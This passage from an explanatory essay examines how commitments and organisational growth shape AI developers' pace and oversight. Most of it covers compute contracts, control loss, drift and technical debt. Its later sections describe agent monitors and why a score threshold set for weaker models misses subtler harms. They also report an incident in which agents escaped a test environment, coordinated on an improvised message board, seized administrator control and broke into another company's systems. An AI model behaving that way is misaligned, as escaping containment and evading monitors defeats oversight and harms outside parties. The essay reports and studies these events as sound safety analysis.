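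A long commitment can also be worth more than it is in the example. A partner who knows that the project can leave next year may refuse to build anything for it, or may charge far more than 2 for that option. If flexibility cost more than 9, the ten people should sign the long contract and accept the risk.

### Computing contracts

AI developers face this choice on a very large scale when they buy computing. Anthropic's commitments were about $895 billion in its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. By the next amendment, eight days later, they had grown to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs until 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under arrangements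 without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

How much of this spending Anthropic could avoid depends on the contract. The most detailed terms come from an earlier, confidential draft that Reuters saw, which covered $518 billion. In that draft, Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the sum either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to the Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

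| Supplier | Amount in the draft | Reported way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion, to 2033 | None for low use: Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to 2036 | Similar to Google |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |

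The first four add up to about $414 billion, which matches the 80%, but that share may not apply to the November total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the published totals as interchangeable, since some include spending that Anthropic has not firmly promised. The agreements with SpaceX, which owns xAI, have also grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026).

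OpenAI's plans are similar in size, but outsiders know less about their terms. CNA describes OpenAI's Stargate project as a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs the company expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI has filed only confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so the public can't yet compare its exit terms with Anthropic's.

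### How fixed payments affect the pace of development

Suppose a developer takes in 100 a year, spends 60 on computing and 20 on everything else, and a safety delay would cut its revenue by a quarter. If it pays for computing only as it uses it, its computing bill also falls by a quarter, to 45, and it still makes a profit of 10. If the computing bill is fixed at 60, it loses 5. The delay reduces the danger by the same amount and costs the public the same in both cases, but with the fixed bill the chief executive has to explain a loss to the shareholders.

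Anthropic is closer to the second case. Observer reports that 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. These customers can cut their spending while the company's own payments continue. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

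The company also needs to grow to meet its existing commitments. The Tech Portal reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. At that pace, annual revenue would be roughly $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in the next twelve months. Later payments are larger. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), about $447.5 billion of the total is due before the end of 2030. Excluding the first year, that averages about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times the annualized revenue. Tom's Hardware separately estimated that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

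Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A six-month delay would cost Anthropic far less than 80% of its sales, since many customers would keep using the older models, but it would give rivals six months to offer something better. A revenue shortfall could also raise Anthropic's borrowing costs. The company may cover certain lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at a discount.

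These commitments don't force Anthropic to hurry in the next few months. At the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owes in the first year. A slowdown also doesn't always reduce revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, while customers wanted more computing than the company could supply. If Anthropic stopped training for a month, it could use many of those machines to serve paying customers, and might earn more for a while. The commitments make it hardest to pause for a long time or to hold back a finished model that customers are waiting for.

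Advance commitments to pay for computing hardware weaken the financial incentive for restraint. A developer that rents machines by the hour saves money by cancelling a training run, but one that has already committed to paying for them saves little by leaving them idle.

Dario Amodei argued in September that the industry should improve its models more slowly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version of the prospectus as ruling out that Anthropic would slow down alone. The contracts may be part of the reason, but a developer with no contracts that slowed down would also lose customers to faster rivals.

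Anthropic had good reasons to sign. It told investors that computing, more than demand, limits its growth. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) says that the company can't serve its customers if the machines arrive late, and pays for idle computers if the customers don't come. CNN Chile also says that the $5 billion of short-term capacity Anthropic bought in the third quarter cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. That extra cost corresponds to the 2 in the two-period example. If it is modest, Anthropic should probably buy more of its computing on short-term contracts, but if short-term capacity costs several times as much, a developer that relied on it would struggle to compete.

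### Could a developer resell or renegotiate?

A contract binds a developer less than its total suggests if the developer can sell or renegotiate it. A developer can get out of a contract when the supplier is willing, as the agreements with xAI show. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) presents these agreements as the exception among deals that mostly favour the suppliers.

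Other suppliers might make concessions later, because a default would hurt them too. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* describes how Google, Broadcom and outside investors finance chips that Anthropic leases, with former crypto-mining companies providing power and buildings. Google could owe up to $44 billion if every lease it has guaranteed defaulted, so it has a strong interest in keeping its tenants solvent. But about $200 billion of contracts depend on Anthropic's revenue growing. These lenders and landlords resemble Arthur's adopters, since each has made plans that assume the earlier deals will hold. Anthropic would need many of them to agree to lower payments, and they might ask for shares or influence in return.

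Resale is harder to judge because the reported terms cover who pays after a default, but not whether Anthropic could sublet machines it was still paying for. UA.News reports that under a $63 billion deal announced in October, Broadcom would make up part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stopped paying and the equipment sold for too little. This protects the lenders but does not give Anthropic a right to leave the deal. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA also considers Google's specialised chips riskier to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

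The price Anthropic could get for its machines would depend on why it wanted to sell. If demand for AI had collapsed, other developers would be selling machines too, and Anthropic would recover little. If Anthropic alone had slowed down because its next model looked dangerous, it would find plenty of buyers, but the most likely ones would be rivals who wanted the machines to train their own models.

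## What does growth do to oversight inside the organisation?

Contracts and investors can make it expensive for a project to slow down, but its own staff may still notice a danger and object. In a team of ten, an engineer who distrusts a test result can easily tell everyone, and the chief executive has to answer. In a company of a thousand, a chief executive who gave each colleague five minutes a month would spend about 83 hours on it, or half their working time.

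A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

The formula counts possible conversations, and most pairs in a large company never need to talk. If the thousand people form 100 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, 9,450 links are enough, less than 2% of the total. But an engineer who worries about another team's work must go through two leaders, and either may soften or forget the message.

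### What gets lost between layers

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models how such losses compound. If each layer carries out a share *a* of what the layer above intends, the share left after L layers is a^L. With a = 0.9 and six layers, about 53% is left (0.9^6). This can happen without laziness or dishonesty if each manager misunderstands a little and puts a little effort into her own department's goals.

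An organisation can still benefit from growth while its control gets worse. If every manager has ten subordinates and each new layer stops a tenth of the work from being done as intended, adding a layer multiplies the staff by ten but multiplies the work done as intended by only nine. This is worthwhile if the lost tenth is ordinary output, but not if it includes the safety tests.

The model assumes that every layer loses the same share, that nobody corrects earlier losses, and that instructions travel only down the chain. Real organisations can do better. A chief executive who reads the test results herself bypasses all six layers. If a safety team with its own line to the top recovers half of what each layer loses, *a* rises to 0.95 and 74% remains after six layers. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated similar remedies, including dual hierarchies and mentoring, for organisations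 with 3 to 11 levels.

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when their supervisors are watching. Checking a few tasks at random then gives people a reason to do all of them properly. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, however, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let the quality of communication in Williamson's model change over time. They conclude from simulations that every organisation probably becomes uncontrollable eventually, and that this can't be reversed. The simulations make this plausible at most, and they don't show how long a project would have before it happened.

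Larry Greiner argues in "Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow" (1972) that the practice managers adopt to solve the problem of one stage of growth causes the next crisis.

| Stage | How the firm works | Crisis that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Founders and staff talk constantly | Nobody is managing the firm |
| Direction | A strong manager gives the orders | Staff who know more than she does feel held back |
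| Delegation | Divisions run themselves | Top managers lose control of them |
| Coordination | Headquarters adds plans, reviews and procedures | Red tape |
| Collaboration | Mixed teams solve problems together | Unknown (Greiner guessed at exhaustion) |

The release rule suits the second stage. In the third, the chief executive may still sign every release, but the product divisions decide which results she sees. Greiner generalised his stages from case studies, and a firm can skip one or get stuck between two. He also expected the crises to come faster in fast-growing industries, which would leave an AI project little time to learn one way of managing before it needs the next.

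### Rule by a few

Greiner assumed that leaders want to solve the problems of growth, but the sociologist Robert Michels thought that leaders benefit from some of them. In *Political Parties* (1911), he examined Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, and found that a small group of officials ran even parties committed to equality. Hundreds of thousands of members can't decide things in a meeting, so they leave the work to full-time officials. The officials learn how the organisation runs, edit its newspapers and manage its money, while most members stop paying attention. An official who lost his post might have to go back to manual work, so he had a strong reason to keep it. Michels concluded that every large organisation ends up this way, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

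In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception to Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that organisations inevitably come to be run by a few people. In the International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union, two parties had competed for decades, and sitting officials regularly lost elections. Printers often worked nights and spent their free time together, in clubs that the union's leaders didn't run. Many local branches were older than the national union and had kept some independence. Printers also earned nearly as much as their officials, so a defeated president could go back to the print shop without losing much income. The three researchers thought that few other unions met these conditions, so the case shows that oligarchy isn't inevitable, but not that it is uncommon.

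Neither study applies directly to an AI developer, because employees don't elect a company's chief executive. But the printers' example suggests that internal critics need a way to talk to colleagues that managers don't control, and need to be able to be overruled without serious financial harm. OpenAI's exit agreements worked against both.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper put its likely value at millions of dollars. OpenAI was threatening to take back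 pay for work already done, whereas companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence.

The company's growth made the same clause far more powerful. A 0.01% stake is worth $10,000 in a company worth $100 million. At $80 billion, roughly OpenAI's value in early 2024, it is worth $8 million, ignoring dilution by new shares. Few people would keep quiet for life about something dangerous to save $10,000. The public also had more need to hear from former staff, who knew how the company tested products that hundreds of millions of people were using.

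Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never used the provision. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that the provision did no harm, because a threat can make people comply without being carried out. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

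*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's reply that he had not known about the provision and should have. On his account, his company was sending out terms he would have rejected, which is a case of control loss. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, but if so, his approval was a weak check on the company.

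Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from the ban on criticising the company. The ban remained where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Former employees still had to protect trade secrets.

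In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such clauses. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. These employees may report it to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so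 a billing engineer who comes across something alarming may have no protection under it. It also does not protect public criticism, which OpenAI's agreements banned.

In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act.

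### How departures from a rule become normal

Even when staff are free to give warnings, those warnings can lose their force through drift, in which people gradually accept departures from a rule because earlier ones did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the best-known case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage on a ring after a flight in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely and tests suggested a wide safety margin, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When rings from later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

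The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. They could not prove that cold had caused the damage. NASA's managers challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Under those procedures, they had come to accept each new piece of bad news. Reports also became shorter on their way up, so senior managers learned that the engineers had accepted a risk, but not how unsure the engineers had been. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned, which probably reassured everyone more than it should have. By the formula for rare failures, 24 successes rule out only a chance of disaster above about 12% per flight, with 95%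 confidence.

We can't tell from a single disaster how often drift ends badly, and plenty of organisations must have accepted similar departures without one. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in "Risk Management in a Dynamic Society" (1997). He described work as moving within three boundaries, past which the organisation goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can bear, or an accident happens. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to reduce their workload, and both efforts push work towards an accident. They notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not find out where the third boundary is until they cross it.

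Extra safeguards can make that boundary even harder to see. Suppose an AI project tests each model for ten days, and two other safeguards catch most of what the tests miss. A team with a deadline cuts the tests to eight days and nothing goes wrong, so eight days becomes normal, and the next team cuts them to six. Meanwhile, the people in charge of the other two safeguards may be making similar cuts, each relying on the remaining safeguards.

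Dropping a precaution is drift if nobody looked for the danger first. If the team had planted known faults in a model and found that an eight-day test caught as many as a ten-day one, switching to the shorter test would be an improvement. Rasmussen mainly advised making the boundary visible to the people working near it, because daily pressure overrides general appeals to be careful.

### When large organisations keep risky work safe

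From the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied large organisations that seemed to avoid disaster for years. They chose air traffic control, the company that ran a Californian nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers. Serious accidents on the carriers' decks were rare, even though each ship had a crew of thousands, many of them very young, and lost a large part of its crew to other postings each year.

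"The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization" (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy for ordinary business, but during flight operations decisions move to whoever knows the problem best. Even junior sailors can stop a landing if they notice a danger. Several people watch the same operation over different channels, and crews train constantly. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later popularised this research, tell of a seaman who reported that he had lost a tool on deck. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman in a ceremony.

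So a large organisation can keep the check that the objecting engineer provided in the room of ten, if it gives her the authority to stop the work and rewards her for using it, even when nothing was wrong. The other conditions are also demanding. Leaders have to put safety ahead of output and pay for spare people and equipment, staff have to understand the technology very well, and outsiders with access have to keep watching. It also helps when failures are visible to everyone, as a crash on deck is.

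Some scholars doubt that even this is enough. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when a system's parts interact in complex ways and failures spread quickly, some accidents are unavoidable, however good the staff are. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of the US nuclear forces. He found a long series of near misses, some partly caused by safety devices, and found that officials had played them down. The Berkeley researchers had also selected organisations that were already doing well, so they couldn't show that the same practices would work in an organisation that was doing badly.

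An AI developer could copy the carriers' authority to stop operations and their treatment of people who report mistakes, but it would find their crews' knowledge harder to match. The crews had decades of experience with a known danger, whereas the developer replaces its models every few months, and a model's worst failures may look like ordinary text.

### A few people and 30,000 agents

AI developers also have to supervise AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research is done by agents and how the company oversees them. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal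 platform.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. In this work, a person still chooses the task and supervises, but Claude completes most of it from a general instruction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at the next and highest level, a model would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with nobody involved. Anthropic has not reached that level in any area it measured. The 26% figure is rough because Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

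Nobody could read everything these agents do. An online monitor screens every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system examines the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most urgent cases reach a human each week.

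Suppose a person needs five seconds to check a decision and ten minutes to read a transcript:

| Material | Amount | Full-time staff needed to read it |
|---|---|---|
| All agent decisions | 1 billion a month | About 8,700 |
| Flagged transcripts | 100,000 a week | About 420 |
| Cases that reach humans | 50 a week | 0.2, or one person for a day |

The reading times are guesses, and the 50 urgent cases surely take longer than ten minutes each. But Anthropic could afford enough staff to read every flagged transcript. At $200,000 a year each, 420 reviewers would cost $84 million, about 0.1% of its annualized revenue. It is less certain whether reviewers would stay alert while reading 240 mostly harmless transcripts a week.

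The number of blocked decisions doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through. If one decision in a million were dangerous and the monitor caught 90% of them, about 100 a month would escape. Anthropic could estimate the share the monitor actually catches by planting known violations. It could also recheck finished work for errors that reviewers missed, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends companies do.

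Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the *oversight gap*. Automation could narrow this gap because agents leave detailed logs, people can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept, and researchers who no longer write code have more time for checking. But agents also produce more work to check, and researchers who stop doing the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

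The few available figures suggest that human attention is becoming scarcer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000. Documented human work on safety and alignment at the company took from January to September to grow by 77%. The October increase may be unusual, and safety research isn't the same as supervision. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports by Anthropic staff that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. If that is even roughly true, an engineer who checks everything she produces has about a twelfth as much time for each piece.

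Anthropic expects the trend to go further. In one of its scenarios, described by The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, although human review of code is already a bottleneck. Such a company would be easier to control in one respect, since 100 people form only 4,950 pairs of colleagues and need few layers of management. But Chan and colleagues warn that decisions about dangerous capabilities could then rest with a handful of people whom hardly anyone can check. If an AI agent publishes releases on the chief executive's instruction, an engineer can no longer delay a release by refusing to publish it. A smaller company also has fewer former employees who could tell the public what happened.

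Outside inspectors could replace part of this check, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data and interviewed staff for an earlier, separate review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Some secrecy of this kind is reasonable, but as long as Anthropic decides what to remove, the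 public has to trust both METR's judgement and the company's.

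## What do later maintainers inherit from early shortcuts?

Most of a project's staff, like outside inspectors, arrive after most of the choices have been made. In a company of a thousand, at most ten people can remember writing the first release software. The rest have to keep it running and deal with whatever was left unfinished.

In a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a large program for managing investments, the American programmer Ward Cunningham compared this kind of unfinished work to debt. A team that ships code before it fully understands the problem gets its program sooner, much as a borrower gets money sooner. Until the team rewrites the code, the parts that aren't quite right create extra work for anyone who deals with them, and this work is like interest on the debt. Cunningham wrote that "a little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly". *Managing Technical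 Debt*, a later article for working programmers, extends the term beyond first-time code and accepts that people sometimes have good reasons for taking on such debt.

### One shortcut, two thousand dependents

Suppose one of the ten engineers takes a shortcut in the release software that saves 10 days. Each component that depends on the software then costs half a day a year in workarounds. With two dependents, that is one day a year, and the shortcut would take ten years to cost as much as it saved. With 2,000 dependents it is 1,000 days a year, or the full-time work of four or five engineers. If the number of dependents starts at two and doubles every year, the shortcut has cost more than it saved by the fourth year:

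| Year | Dependents | Days lost that year | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 127 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,047 |

The engineer who saved the 10 days may have left long before year 11, and most of the people who lose days in that year hadn't joined when he took the shortcut. He could take it without anyone settling who would do the extra work later.

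Repairs also take longer. If a repair takes the original 10 days plus a day to adapt each dependent, it takes 12 days at the start and 2,010 days once there are 2,000 dependents. But the late repair saves 1,000 days a year, so it recovers that time in about two years, whereas the early one would have taken twelve years to do so if the project had never grown. The late repair is therefore well worth making, but it may not happen, because a manager who expects to change jobs in eighteen months would have to commit the time and would leave before the project recovered it.

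The shortcut may also have been a good decision. Ten days is 5% of a month's work for a team of ten, and saving them could decide whether the team launches before its money runs out. A thousand days of extra work later is about 0.2% of a year's work for 2,000 engineers, which a successful company can easily absorb. The danger comes from shortcuts whose later effects include harm to other people, such as release software that makes it difficult to add a second approver.

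The software engineer Martin Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that people also overestimate how much time shortcuts save at first. He argues that within weeks, poor code starts to slow down the people who wrote it, so a team that keeps taking shortcuts may finish later than one that worked carefully.

### How modest projects became infrastructure

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored the year 1965 as 65 because computer memory was expensive. Alan Greenspan, who had written such programs before he ran the US central bank, told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved and had never imagined the programs would last more than a few years. Many of these programs were still calculating pensions and interest payments as 2000 approached, when a computer might have read 00 as 1900. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments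 would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

That figure doesn't prove the programmers were wrong. Leon Kappelman and Phil Scott argued in 1996 that businesses had saved more on storage over the decades than the repairs would cost. Some of the repairs may have been unnecessary, since countries that spent much less also had few serious failures. But the people who did the repairs had to search through millions of lines of old code, often without help from the people who wrote it, and by a deadline nobody could postpone.

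OpenSSL's users multiplied while hardly anybody paid for its upkeep. A small group of volunteers started the free encryption library in 1998, and by 2014 much of the web relied on it. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote that year that it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. A contributor had left out a check on the length of a message, and the developer who reviewed his code didn't notice. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and the internet research firm Netcraft estimated that it exposed about half a million trusted websites.

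OpenSSL had almost nobody whose job was to look for mistakes, although some of the world's largest companies used its code. More staff might still have missed that mistake, since reviewers at rich companies miss things too. Within weeks of the disclosure, a group of these companies promised nearly $4 million over three years for neglected open-source projects. They could have afforded to do so much earlier, but each could use OpenSSL without contributing, and none was responsible for it.

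### What machine learning adds

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes kinds of technical debt that ordinary software rarely has. The paper predates ChatGPT by several years and concerns systems that rank advertisements or filter spam.

The first problem maintainers inherit is entangled inputs, which Sculley and colleagues summed up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model scores loan applicants by income and rent, which usually rise and fall together, and training gave them equal weight. If engineers remove rent and retrain the model, income takes over nearly all of the weight. An error in somebody's income record then affects the score about twice as much as before, even though nobody has changed the part of the system that handles income.

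Models also acquire undeclared users. A fraud team might start using the loan scores without telling the loan model's maintainers. When the maintainers retrain the model and the scores shift, the fraud team's cut-off stops working, and neither team knows why. Feedback loops are even harder to notice. The loan model learns from repayments, but only approved applicants can repay, so it never receives the data that would correct a wrongful rejection.

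The paper relied on the engineers' experience and didn't measure how common these debts were. The debts are probably more severe in language models, because developers can't easily trace which training texts caused which behaviour, thousands of businesses build on the outputs, and some of those outputs end up in the training data of later models.

### Debt in AI-written code

Models now also write much of the code that later engineers will maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 public software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed higher. Most of the extra warnings came from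 having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher after the researchers adjusted for project size.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checks on code before and after about 302,600 changes marked as AI-written. They counted 484,366 new problems, of which 89% were untidiness, such as unused variables, that makes code harder to maintain. About 23% of the problems they could track were still there in the latest version of the code. The AI tools removed slightly more untidiness than they added, but introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. These figures can't show that AI writes worse code than people do, because there are no matching measurements for human programmers.

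*Echoes of AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that code written with AI help is harder for later developers to build on. In its experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, one group added a feature to a web application, some with AI help and some without. New developers then had to build on the results without AI, and there was no consistent difference in how easily they could do so. This is close to a direct test of what later maintainers inherit, but it covers one small task, and the assistants of the time wrote far less by themselves than current agents do.

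The best evidence against the view that AI-written code leaves maintainers with more to repair comes from a company where AI went from writing almost none of the code to about 90% of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked for twice as many completed changes per engineer within a year. Active developers went from proposing an average of about 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the AI had been writing a lot of obviously broken code, the engineers would probably have had to undo more of it.

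But reversals are a poor measure of slow-growing debt. The shortcut in the worked example would not have caused one, because the software worked. People at the company also reviewed a smaller share of changes, down from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of changes with a comment stayed at roughly eight or nine per developer each month, while the number without one rose from about 13 to 35. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out problems that appear later.

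AI developers' own public code shows a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that had no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% before these tools arrived to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. Because their rate was already low, AI can't be the whole explanation.

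### Safeguards built for weaker models

Later staff inherit safeguards too, and each safeguard includes a guess about what the models can do. Suppose a monitor blocks any action with a risk score above 0.9, because nearly all of an old model's harmful actions scored higher than that. If a stronger model finds subtler ways to do harm that score about 0.8, the monitor won't block them. The monitor still works as it did before, so routine maintenance would not reveal a fault.

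In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. For these tests, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do, so containment depended heavily on the isolated environment in which the agents worked. Agents escaped that environment on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

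In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it had balanced security against usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. It already monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but mainly when they were doing internal coding work, and much less in research tests like these. Staff had several chances to discover that these arrangements were out of date:

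| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing an internal service during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
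| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A further alert pointed to unusual activity | By the next day, OpenAI had connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The agents could get out because the environment was outdated, but that does not explain why OpenAI took two months to respond adequately. By late May, some of its staff had evidence that the old assumptions were wrong. On 27 June, people saw agents break a rule and let the test continue, which looks like drift. In early July, engineers fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the tests then resumed on the assumption that the environment could hold these models.

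Some of this was hard to foresee. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and OpenAI attributes their behaviour to a rare combination of circumstances. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its methods after learning what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raises a broader doubt about whether test environments can keep up with models that are getting better at finding weaknesses on their own.

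METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore provides little independent check on OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed in May and June.

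### California's lawsuit

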